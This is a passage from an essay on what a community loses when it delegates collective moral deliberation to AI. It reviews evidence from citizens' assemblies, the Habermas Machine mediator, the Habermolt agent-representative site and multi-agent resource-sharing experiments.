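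Most pessimists have no objection to this. Hills accepts moral advice that people assess critically, and for Howell, whether someone is deferring depends on what sustains the belief, not on what prompted it. This suggests asking whether Nora would change her mind if the chatbot reversed its answer without giving new reasons. If she would, she is still deferring, however many arguments she can recite. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can itself be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. Fileva would say that once Nora understands, her belief no longer rests on testimony. Both views allow for good conversations but describe them differently.

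Reasons that a user can check help little if the user does not check them, and Landes and colleagues' results suggest that people often look only for obvious faults. Sliwa warns that checking can also go wrong. If Nora is worn out from caring for her father, an argument that would bring her relief may convince her too easily, and she may do better to trust a friend who has nothing at stake.

Nora also can't check a reason that the chatbot never mentions. If it gives the same three arguments to everyone who asks, a whole electorate could examine them carefully and still overlook a fourth. A disabled neighbour might tell her what it is like to hear strangers say they would rather die than live as he does, but she would have to talk to him to find out.

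## What collective deliberation produces besides a decision

If Nora talks to her disabled neighbour about assisted dying before the referendum, the conversation may not change how either of them votes, but each would understand the other's vote better.

An AI system might give a town council the same ranking that six evening meetings would have reached, but the meetings might also have left residents with better-informed opinions and more civic capacity, meaning the skills, dispositions and relationships that let citizens settle disagreements together. Residents would have had to justify their claims to one another, which might have helped the seventy households that missed out to accept the result. Residents might also have come to trust one another more after six evenings of arguing face to face.

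It is easy to count better-informed opinions twice. The value of the decision that people would have reached, *q*<sub>P</sub>, already includes any improvement these opinions make to the ranking, so *b* should include only what residents keep after the decision.

The idea that public bodies are worth having for their effect on their members is old. Alexis de Tocqueville, who travelled through America in the 1830s, thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but valued them for teaching citizens to take responsibility. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* uses this example to contrast two purposes of civic life, collecting people's preferences and forming citizens, and argues that most projects on AI and democracy serve only the first.

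### What members of an assembly practise

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, lists seven capacities that members exercise. DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* (2026) calls them "muscles", because they supposedly grow with use and weaken without it. If the town chose forty residents by lot to recommend a rule for its care scheme, they might exercise the capacities as follows:

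- Self-reflection. Members work out what they already think and why. A man who assumes that long-standing residents come first asks himself whether he would agree if he had just moved in.
- Reasoning. They question experts, compare rival claims and look for gaps in the evidence, such as how many people were too ill to apply.
- Dialogue. They listen, take turns, and offer reasons that someone with a different view could accept.
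- Vulnerability. They say what they feel, put up with open conflict, and hear from people whose lives the rule would affect.
- Collaboration. They sort dozens of suggestions into themes, look for compromises and settle on a recommendation that they all regard as theirs.
- Imagination. They picture arrangements that do not exist yet, such as a rota of volunteers for households just below the cut-off, and think through what would follow.
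- Facilitation. They draw out quiet members and keep quarrels productive. Professionals usually lead this work, but DemNext thinks the best ones gradually hand it over to the group.

DemNext illustrates vulnerability, the least familiar item on the list, with Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, which met before the 2018 referendum that ended the country's constitutional ban. Members heard testimony from people affected by the abortion laws, which DemNext considers one of the assembly's most consequential moments. A written summary could have given members the same facts without requiring them to face those people.

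Collaboration includes work that looks like tedious clerical work, such as grouping ideas into themes. One facilitator told DemNext that this grouping "is the heart of the process", and others have noticed participants lose energy when software does it instead. These are practitioners' impressions, and the whole list of capacities comes from practice rather than measurement. DemNext accepts that the capacities overlap and that researchers still need ways to measure them. Most studies of assemblies measure simpler things, such as members' knowledge, policy views, and confidence about politics.

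### How opinions change, and change back

America in One Room, the best-known American experiment on deliberation, took place in Dallas in September 2019. The research organisation NORC recruited 523 registered voters from around the country, and a control group of 844 who only answered questionnaires. The participants read briefing materials that advisers with opposing views had checked for balance. Over a long weekend, they discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts.

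Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of these at the start. By the end, the parties' average ratings had moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). Republican support for the toughest immigration measures and Democratic support for the most ambitious redistributive measures fell by as much as 40 percentage points. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

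Ten months later, participants had moved most of the way back to their earlier positions on an index of the 26 divisive proposals, and their overall change since the start no longer differed clearly from the control group's. Fishkin and colleagues point out that this matters little if the purpose is to advise a government, which can act on what people thought while the arguments were fresh. But it does matter for *b*, because if residents return to their old opinions within a year, the town benefits from their better judgement mainly through the decision, and by assumption the AI system has supplied the same decision.

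An Austrian assembly took up the more plainly moral question of who should have how much. In 2024 the heiress Marlene Engelhorn gave the Good Council for Redistribution €25 million to allocate. Its organisers invited 10,000 residents at random, and an algorithm chose 50 members from those who volunteered, balancing the group by characteristics such as age and education. The members met for six weekends and heard from experts on wealth, taxation and philosophical theories of distributive justice. They then decided by consent, so any member could halt a proposal by raising a serious objection.

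*The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) compared members with volunteers whom the algorithm had not chosen. Members became better at estimating how much of the country's wealth the richest 1% own, and they converged on specific tax proposals, notably one that would exempt the first €1 million. But their average support for redistribution did not rise, perhaps because most had supported it from the start. The assembly therefore seems to have helped people work out what their existing values required, as the artificial moral advisor is meant to do for individuals. The researchers could not separate the effects of discussion from those of the expert talks, or from the influence of being in an assembly that an heiress had created because she wanted wealth shared more equally.

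Discussion can also push people further apart. Research on small groups has typically found that members become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, which some call the "law of small-group polarization". *When deliberation produces persuasion rather than polarization* reports a field experiment in which people randomly assigned to small groups to discuss American fiscal policy persuaded one another instead. Random assignment probably helped, because it mixes people who disagree. If only relatives of those on the waiting list come to the town's meetings, they may well go home more convinced that waiting time should decide everything.

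### Whether people become better citizens

Although the Dallas participants' opinions reverted, other changes lasted. After ten months they were more likely than the control group to be following the presidential campaign closely and to think their political opinions were worth listening to. More of them also knew which party controlled each house of Congress. They had not shown this gain at the end of the weekend, so they apparently learned it on their own later. Fishkin and colleagues call these changes a "civic awakening" and find them concentrated among people with middling policy views, who had been among the least engaged.

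The researchers also found a large difference in voting. Shortly before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. It would be surprising if one weekend a year earlier had caused such a large gap. The researchers estimated that participants' shift to the left during the weekend raised their probability of voting for Biden by only about two percentage points, or six among people with middling views, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The two groups were similar beforehand in party affiliation and on most measures of political knowledge, but people willing to spend a long weekend discussing policy may differ in other ways from people who will only fill in a questionnaire.

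Other studies support some lasting gain in civic capacity, but they disagree about what people gain. Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs combined 100 quantitative studies of democratic innovations published between 1980 and 2020. They found that people who take part in minipublics (citizens' assemblies and similar forums) gain knowledge, reasoning skills and internal efficacy (confidence in their own political competence). Of these, reasoning skills are closest to what people would lose if the argument about moral deskilling is right.

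Assemblies run by governments or private sponsors have had more mixed results. *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies* used the random selection of members for Lisbon's assembly as a natural experiment. After two full days of discussion, members knew more about the issue and had more external efficacy, the belief that the political system responds to people like them. Their internal efficacy, the belief that they can understand and take part in politics, did not rise, and they were no better at recognising how hard collective decisions are. In Austria, Disslbacher and colleagues found no measurable effect on either kind of efficacy or on wider civic engagement, but their main analysis included only 38 council members and could have missed a modest effect.

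Disslbacher and colleagues suggest that the Good Council failed to make its members more politically active because it had no ties to political institutions. The Lisbon result fits this explanation, since a city government ran that assembly. But participants in the Dallas event, which also had no official mandate, gained confidence in their own opinions.

Giving an assembly real power may even hinder its members' reasoning. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* compared 22 minipublics and found that members' reasoning improved most where they began with group-building activities, deliberated for a long time and voted little or not at all. Where the minipublic had a large influence on the final decision, reasoning improved less, stayed the same or got worse. The cases were few and differed in many ways, so this pattern doesn't establish a cause. Still, it raises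 a difficulty for Cosmos Institute's view that people become citizens by being responsible for the consequences of what they decide together. Residents who know that their vote will decide which families get care may learn responsibility, but they may also bargain harder and listen less.

The control groups in Dallas and Austria did not take part in any organised alternative, so participants' gains could have come partly from briefings and expert panels. An AI system could provide much of that information without a meeting. To measure what the town would lose by delegating, researchers would have to compare residents who deliberated with residents who received the AI system's decision, its reasons and the same evidence.

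### Acceptance by those who lose

The seventy households that miss out have the most reason to object to the ranking, so their acceptance is a demanding test of its legitimacy. Deliberative democrats such as Jürgen Habermas hold that a collective decision is legitimate if it comes from free and equal reasoning among people who are open to better arguments. Weinberg (2026) explains in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that, on this view, adding up votes or preferences is not enough. The town also owes the losing households reasons they could accept and a chance to respond.

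At a meeting, a woman whose father has missed out can object that the frailty score ignores his two falls last winter. Somebody has to answer her, and if nobody can, the residents may change the rule. An AI system that has already produced the final ranking could give her an equally clear and perhaps more patient explanation. But she could not have influenced the ranking, and no neighbour would have had to tell her in person why another family came first.

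Collective deliberation may also make people accept decisions more readily. In a preregistered survey experiment with 1,308 people, *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* (2025) found that involving a minipublic could make a decision-making process seem substantially more legitimate. Small biases in the minipublic's membership reduced this gain considerably, and larger ones eliminated it. In *Scaling Up?*, a study in Ireland, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2024) found that the gain could also vanish when a government did not follow a minipublic's recommendations.

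These results come from surveys of what people think of a process, which are a weak guide to how a family will react when it is refused care. The political scientist Emilien Paulis and a co-author also note that people's acceptance of a policy seems to depend more on its content than on who made it or how. If so, most of the acceptance that the meetings would have secured might remain when an AI system takes over, because the ranking is the same. Procedure could still matter most to people who dislike the content, since they have no other reason to accept it.

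Assemblies can also let officials avoid justifying themselves. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* argues that legitimacy requires citizens to claim a right to justification from those who govern them, and that minipublics can sideline such claims by serving the authorities. A council might tell the seventy households that forty randomly chosen residents have spoken, and treat that as settling the matter. It could use an AI system's ranking in the same way. On this argument, the town most needs to keep the habit of demanding reasons from the council, and it could lose that habit with either an assembly or an AI system.

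### Trust and its limits

There is less evidence that deliberation builds trust between participants than that it produces knowledge. DemNext cites studies in which members of citizens' assemblies became more tolerant of other people's political views and more trusting of fellow citizens. It also describes a "felt accountability" that develops when people depend on one another's judgement to finish a piece of work. DemNext doubts that any AI tool could strengthen this. The doubt is reasonable, because members come to trust one another by finding that others have kept their word or changed their minds in good faith.

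But such feelings may not last. A year after Dallas, participants' feelings towards supporters of the other party had mostly returned to what they were before, according to a summary on the education site PolicyEd. They presumably had little contact after flying home. Residents of one town keep seeing each other, so trust or grudges between them might last longer.

Assemblies also have advantages that most public meetings lack, such as trained facilitators, balanced briefings and payment for attendance. The Good Council paid members €1,200 a weekend and provided childcare and interpreters. Evidence from such assemblies probably overstates what the town would gain from six ordinary evenings in a council chamber, where a few confident people may do most of the talking. It is more useful for estimating what the town could gain if it gave its meetings similar support.

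### People who were not in the room

If a town has 20,000 residents and eighty attend the meetings, only one in 250 gets practice at deliberating. Even a small effect on each of the other 249 could therefore matter in total. In *Innovations in Democratic Governance*, Michels (2011) concluded that only those who took part noticed the benefits of citizen participation, and that they were often few.

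The later review by van der Does and Jacquet (2023), *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, is slightly more encouraging. It covers 60 studies published between 1999 and 2018, and uses "spillover" to mean both lasting effects on participants and effects on people who did not take part. The evidence for most kinds of spillover was tentative or mixed, but there were a few consistent results for each group.

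The effects of deliberation could spread through conversation. *Expanding the Conversation* reports a field experiment in which randomly selected Americans attended an online session with their US senator. Attending greatly increased how much they discussed the session's topics with other people, whatever their personal characteristics. If each of the eighty residents explained the ranking to five others, four hundred more people would hear some of the reasons from someone they know.

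A minipublic can also affect people outside it through what it publishes. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of randomly selected citizens examines a proposal before a public vote and writes up its findings for voters. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, which analyses thirteen experiments on these reviews, notes that the findings can improve voters' knowledge of policy even when party loyalty would normally hinder this. An AI system could write a similar document, so this benefit might survive delegation if voters trusted the AI's document as much as the citizens'.

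### Valuable in itself, or for its results

All this evidence concerns results. Some people think that deliberating together is also valuable in itself, because members of a community ought to make the rules they live under. Even if the AI system supplied the same ranking, and some harmless treatment gave every resident the skills, trust and acceptance that the meetings would have produced, they would think the town had lost something, because its residents had not governed themselves. Someone who values deliberation only for its results would have no reason to hold the meetings in that case.

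Cosmos Institute argues for collective deliberation mostly on the basis of its effects on citizens, rather than the decisions it produces. Its main example is ancient Athens, where the assembly met about forty times a year and most male citizens served a year on the council that set its agenda. Although a few administrators could have decided faster, the institute thinks Athenians accepted the slower system because its purpose was to form citizens. But wide participation did not guarantee good moral judgement, since the same assembly put its own generals to death after the battle of Arginusae. It also excluded women, slaves and foreigners, who had to live with its decisions.

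If deliberation is valuable in itself, it does not matter that opinions revert after ten months, just as a friendship that ends can still have been worthwhile. But this view leaves open how much self-government is worth. If the AI system's ranking were better than the residents' own and would keep several frail people out of hospital, the town would need a strong reason to prefer making its own, and those people would suffer most from that choice.

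If deliberation is valuable for its results, the town might get them without making the decision itself. The Dallas participants decided nothing, yet they remained more politically engaged. Residents could perhaps let the AI system rank the households and still meet to discuss what fairness requires. But they would then save little of *c*, the time and trouble of deliberating. They might also not turn up, since many people go to meetings because they want to affect the outcome.

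### How much deliberation there is to lose

Sceptics reply to worries about lost deliberation that most people hardly deliberate now. DemNext counts more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar processes worldwide. If each had a hundred members, they would have involved about 100,000 of the world's more than five billion adults. "Realist" theorists of democracy, such as the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, go further. They regard the idea that informed citizens make reasoned choices as a fairy tale, and think that voters mostly follow group loyalties. If they are right, an AI system that takes over a public decision usually replaces officials, party loyalty or advertising.

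The few who take part are also partly self-selected. Lisbon's assembly did not reserve places for different social groups, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that its members more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education. Balancing the membership does not fully solve the problem. The Good Council's social make-up closely matched that of the Austrian population, but its volunteers were more politically engaged and more favourable to redistribution than other Austrians. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports another Austrian field experiment, in which people who accepted standard invitations differed from the population in how far they felt in control of their lives.

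Self-selection lowers the opportunity cost of delegating deliberation to AI. In Dallas, the lasting gains were greatest among people who had been less engaged beforehand, who are also the least likely to volunteer. An assembly full of residents who already follow local politics would mostly give practice to the people who need it least, so the town would lose less by replacing it with an AI system.

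The objection affects some products of deliberation more than others. Only people who attend get the practice, so low attendance greatly reduces the gain in civic capacity. Acceptance can spread much further, because people who never go to meetings may still care that they could have gone, or that people like them were there. Counting assemblies also leaves out juries, union branches, parish councils, tenants' associations and family arguments, where people also have to give reasons to one another. Nobody knows how much of all deliberation happens in these settings.

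The council's past behaviour also affects the calculation. If there was only a one-in-ten chance that it would have held the six meetings, handing the decision to an AI system forgoes, on average, a tenth of *b* and saves a tenth of *c*. But the best available alternative may differ from what the council usually does. A council that can afford an AI system could perhaps afford a good facilitator for a few evenings. Large events are also becoming easier to hold. Fishkin and colleagues report that an online platform has hosted up to 1,000 people in 104 small groups, though the national holiday they hope for, on which the whole country would deliberate before an election, is still a distant prospect.

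A council that has held open meetings about its care scheme for twenty years would therefore lose fairly definite benefits by delegating the decision. A council that has never held such meetings would lose only the chance to start them, but it would have less reason to try once an AI system had given it a cheap and competent ranking.

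## AI as mediator and AI as representative in group deliberation

If the council uses an AI mediator or AI representatives instead of handing over the decision, the outcome still depends on what residents think. How much of *b* the town keeps depends on which parts of the deliberation it leaves to residents.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The system is a "caucus mediator", like a divorce mediator who goes back and forth between two rooms. Each participant deals with it in private, and the participants never speak to one another.

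Suppose five residents use it to discuss whether the longest wait should come first. A round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each resident has five minutes to write an opinion. In the experiments, people wrote 65 words on average, usually a position and a reason for it.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. Another model predicts, from each resident's opinion, how that resident would rank the candidates.
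4. The system combines these predicted rankings in a simulated election, which decides what statements the residents see.
5. The residents rank those statements themselves, and their own rankings pick the winner.
6. Each resident writes a private critique of the winner.
7. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and the residents rank these too.
8. The residents choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

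The simulated election is the main difference from asking a chatbot to summarise five opinions. It gives each resident's predicted ranking equal weight, and its voting rule prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote. But a wrong prediction misrepresents that resident's vote. If the model often mispredicts the rankings of people who write in non-standard English, they have less influence on which statements the group sees, and they cannot correct predictions that the system never shows them.

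The residents still have to form and express an opinion, judge a proposal and say what is wrong with it, but they do not question one another, answer objections or look for a compromise themselves. For example, a resident who writes that long waits should count has practised giving a reason, but has not had to give it to a family that applied last month.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with people, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The human mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers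 adjusted for length.

The AI did modestly better than amateur mediators, who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. A professional mediator might have done better. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. Participants preferred the statement revised after the critiques to the original in about two thirds of cases, and a further experiment showed that this was not only because they saw the revised statement later.

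The groups also became less divided. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on either side of a question, rose by about 8 points on average. A 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60, so if nobody is neutral, the average rise amounts to one person changing sides in one in five groups. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. After most rounds, however, participants reported that their view had not changed.

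According to the paper's summary, groups did not converge when people "directly exchanged views, unmediated". The 372 people in that condition read and rated one another's written opinions but did not talk. The experiment therefore shows that a good group statement brings people's views closer together than separate opinions do, but not that an AI mediator does so more than a conversation would. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be this kind of mediation rather than anything special about AI.

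The statements gave reasonable weight to minority opinions. On questions that divided a group, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, measured by text similarity. People's own positions still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

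The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects members for assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions in small groups. Agreement rose as before, and on five questions there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused these shifts.

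This assembly also did not hear experts or gather facts, as an ordinary one would have. It spent three hours on nine questions, while the Austrian council spent six weekends on one subject. The test shows that the procedure works with a representative group, but it provides little evidence about whether people gain the knowledge and civic capacity that longer assemblies sometimes produce.

### The missing encounter

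In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the procedure is not deliberation. Sætra pictures people making policy in separate pods, interacting only with the machine. They avoid the friction of a meeting, but Sætra thinks the most important democratic work happens through that friction, because a neighbour's anger can reveal what the neighbour values. The experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect, trust or understand one another, so the system may have produced wording that everyone could accept without easing the underlying conflict.

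Sætra also worries about the system's apparent neutrality. If residents assume that a machine has no side, they may examine its draft less critically than a neighbour's. The procedure partly guards against this by requiring a critique, but the experiments did not compare how closely people examined drafts they attributed to a machine and drafts they attributed to a person.

Other critics object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, so a system optimised for consensus may work against the kind of reasoning he valued. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, criticise the use of such tools in citizens' assemblies as an attempt to solve political problems with technology.

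Tessler and co-authors answer some of these points in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They concede that their procedure largely lacks trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a policy may fail in practice if people support it on paper but do not trust one another. But they treat the question of whether a good proposal needs these qualities as empirical and still open. Privacy can also help people speak candidly. A resident who thinks newcomers should wait may say so to a machine but keep quiet in front of newcomers.

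On consensus, they answer that common ground need not mean agreement. A group statement can record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, which gives the next meeting an agenda. For the town, a statement that all residents accept frailty as a reason but are split on waiting time would be more useful than a vague formula about fairness. In the experiments, however, the system was trained to maximise endorsement, and many people can endorse a vague formula.

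The reply also considers people who would otherwise be left out of the deliberation. Its opening example is the American system for allocating donated kidneys, a problem much like the town's. Public consultation produced a formula that patients and doctors praised, but the process took two decades. An AI mediator could in principle include a thousand residents at once. The paper suggests dividing them into a hundred groups of ten, finding common ground in each group, and then combining the groups' statements in two more stages, so that people could inspect the result at every level. Nobody had tested this when the paper appeared. The original experiments used groups of about five, and the paper acknowledges that statements written for very large groups might be bland.

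Some evidence suggests that it matters whether participants meet each other. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared one-on-one conversations between people and a language model with the results of deliberative polls, including America in One Room. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views, but there was no evidence that the conversations brought Republicans and Democrats closer together, as the polls had. The comparison is uneven because the conversations averaged ten minutes, while the American poll lasted a long weekend. The researchers also had not planned this analysis in advance, and the chatbots were not acting as mediators. Still, changing many people's views evidently does not guarantee that opponents will move closer together.

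AI can also help with a group discussion without replacing it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in groups of three to different preparations for a discussion. Some first talked with a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them. On an index of discourse quality, their groups then scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had not reflected and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had reflected alone. The gain was largest where members disagreed. Chatbot users also reported more empathy for people who dissented. The effects were fairly small, but participants in such a design still do the arguing themselves.

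### Trials in two English councils

Two English councils have tried digital tools with residents who still talked to one another. *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) describes two three-hour meetings about local climate policy that the researchers held in Kirklees in April 2026. The 29 participants, mostly women of Pakistani background, came from a community that such consultations seldom reach. At one meeting, the AI served as an adviser rather than a mediator. Facilitators could type participants' questions into a chatbot that drew on local documents, then read its answers aloud.

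The group with the chatbot wrote fewer proposals than the group without it, 18 compared with 24, because consulting the chatbot slowed the discussion. Two council officers and a researcher scored the proposals without knowing which group had written them. The chatbot group's proposals scored about 37% higher on average. Both groups wrote some highly rated proposals, but the group without the chatbot also wrote weak ones. One officer's scores add up to almost the same total for each group, 121 points with the chatbot and 123 without. A council that has to read every proposal would prefer the shorter list, but one that wants only the best few might notice little difference.

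The trial is too small to settle the matter. Each meeting had three tables, so one knowledgeable or talkative participant could affect several proposals, yet the report's significance tests treat every proposal as independent. Participants were equally satisfied with both meetings. Some chatbot users rated their own knowledge of climate change lower afterwards, and the facilitators worried that people would trust their own experience less. These users may instead have become more realistic about what they knew.

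Camden's trial, like the town's scheme, was about adult social care. Camden Council's *Take part in Britain's largest digital democracy trial* (2026) invited residents aged 16 and over to say what would matter most if they or a relative needed care. Demos, the think tank that ran the trial with the council and other partners, says in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* that more than 1,200 took part. A group of 41, chosen at random to reflect the borough, then discussed the subject in three online sessions. Their ideas went back to the wider public for comment before the group met again.

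For part of each discussion, software replaced the human facilitator and prompted people who had not spoken. Some groups were silent at first but improved with time. In each session, between 83% and 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their views. One participant said that two others "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. Several would have liked to see each other during the audio-only parts. Demos, which was assessing its own trial, remains undecided about doing without human facilitators.

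Removing the facilitator in Camden had an unusual effect on the opportunity cost, because it may have given participants more practice than they would have had with a professional in charge. The software did only a small part of the facilitator's job, so participants had to keep the conversation going themselves, which is one of the capacities that DemNext wants assemblies to build. This also led to some awkward silences. If the software had drafted the compromises too, participants would have lost practice in drafting them.

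### How Habermolt works

A carer who works nights may not have time for even a short online session. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABERMOLT* how their public website, Habermolt, represents such people. Each user can set up an agent on the site or connect one they already run elsewhere.

The agent begins by interviewing its user and writing what it learns into a memory, a plain text document that it uses in every later deliberation. It checks the open deliberations for new topics as often as the user chooses, and joins the ones for which it rates its memory of the user as sufficient. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf without asking. Low and colleagues call this autonomous participation. The user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, but the agent first interviews the user about that topic.

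Once in a deliberation, an agent can read all the other opinions. It may propose a statement for the whole group, and it ranks every statement that any agent has proposed. The site combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs. Suppose seven agents rank three statements about the care scheme:

| Agents | Top choice | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
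| 3 | Frailest first | Longest wait first | Lottery |
| 2 | Longest wait first | Lottery | Frailest first |
| 2 | Lottery | Frailest first | Longest wait first |

Frailty beats waiting time by 5 to 2, and waiting time beats the lottery by 5 to 2, but the lottery beats frailty by 4 to 3. These majorities form a cycle, so no statement beats both of the others. The Schulze method compares chains of majorities, rating each chain by its smallest majority. The chain from frailty through waiting time to the lottery has a strength of 5, while the strongest chain from the lottery back to frailty has a strength of 4. Frailty therefore ranks above the lottery, and by the same reasoning above waiting time, so it wins.

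The result can change until someone closes the deliberation. When an agent adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents update theirs. Users can change their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the site then recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

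A comparison with a meeting and with the Habermas Machine shows where human work remains:

| Task | Meeting | Habermas Machine | Habermolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating an opinion | Residents | Residents | Agents, based on interviews |
| Considering others' opinions | Residents | AI system; residents see its group statements | Agents |
| Drafting a compromise | Residents | AI system | Agents |
| Raising objections | Residents | Residents, in writing | Residents, by editing their agent's work |
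| Choosing the outcome | Residents | Residents | Agents |

Habermolt leaves its users two tasks, answering the interview and correcting the agent. Its claim to represent them depends on how well these work.

### What the agents wrote and who corrected them

By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents, which had produced 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The 766 autonomous opinions in the analysis averaged 0.745, while opinions that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is".

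This suggests that agents fill gaps in their information about a person with whatever their language model tends to write. But the lower figure is based on only 33 opinions. People who complete an interview may also hold more distinctive views, or choose topics that divide people more. And the measure compares texts, so some of the similarity could be in style. Two residents could agree that the frailest should come first but word it differently, or disagree in nearly identical prose.

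Giving agents more information about the user did not help. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like the others. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747. Asking people about the question at hand did seem to make a difference. A resident's general profile may record that she values fairness, but every side in the dispute over the care scheme would claim to value it.

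The winning statements had a different problem in that they were hard to act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions, in ten deliberations, with two language models as judges. Both judges rated Habermolt's own method as the most representative, but its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how readily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about whether the agents would prefer the specific statements. Comparing these with ordinary summaries from each agent's point of view, one judge preferred the specific statement in 26% of clear cases and the other in 87%. The researchers did not ask the users themselves. If the pattern holds, the town could end up with a statement that every agent accepts but that is too vague to use for ranking households.

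Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been content with what their agents wrote, or may never have looked at it. In a later essay, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys suggest that people do not check when the outcome will change nothing for them. A family waiting for home care might check more carefully. Low and Duys also say that an agent nobody corrects comes to reflect the company that built its model instead of its user.

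Correcting the agent's memory affects what it writes from then on, but doesn't change opinions it has already submitted elsewhere. Even a diligent user therefore has more old mistakes to find as the agent joins more deliberations. A carer who signed up because she had no time for meetings is unlikely to have time to check all these earlier submissions.

### Whether people change when their agents deliberate

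Low and colleagues leave open whether deliberation by agents can change the people they represent. Many theorists value deliberation because exchanging reasons changes what people want, and absent users miss most of that exchange. They may reconsider after reading the winning statement, but the site does not yet have a way to distinguish the reasons people edit their opinions. A user may be correcting the agent's mistake or may have changed their mind, perhaps because of something they read elsewhere.

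Researchers could begin to find out by interviewing users before a deliberation and again some weeks later, after showing a random half of them the outcome and the reasons for it. They would also need a comparison group that deliberated in person, since reading a summary might change opinions without producing any of the trust or skill that people gain from a discussion.

A better agent would not remove the difficulty. Low and colleagues describe earlier work that sets a demanding standard for digital representatives, under which the group should reach the same outcome as if the people had taken part themselves. The woman whose father has applied might believe that those who have waited longest should come first, but a neighbour caring for a dying husband would have changed her mind at the meeting. A perfect agent would predict this and support the frailest on her behalf. The town would get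 the same decision as from a meeting, but she would still believe that waiting time should decide, and would discover that her own agent had helped to put her father further down the list.

An agent that only repeated what she had said in the interview would avoid that surprise, but nothing could persuade it. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) draws a related distinction between AI delegates, which reproduce people's stated preferences, and AI trustees, which act in people's interests even when those differ from their stated preferences. Human politicians face the same choice, and they can explain to voters why they changed their position. An agent could also explain itself, but it is unknown whether she would accept the explanation from a system that was supposed to speak for her.

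### One agent each, or one for everybody

Separate agents can also serve a group badly in more practical ways. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. They used up to five recent models in 77 scenarios, in which people shared a computing budget, a queue for releasing software, the calendar of a full clinic, or a group order or booking. The agents in a team could send one another messages. For two of Anthropic's models, the average results as a percentage of the best possible were:

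| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent each | Opus 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

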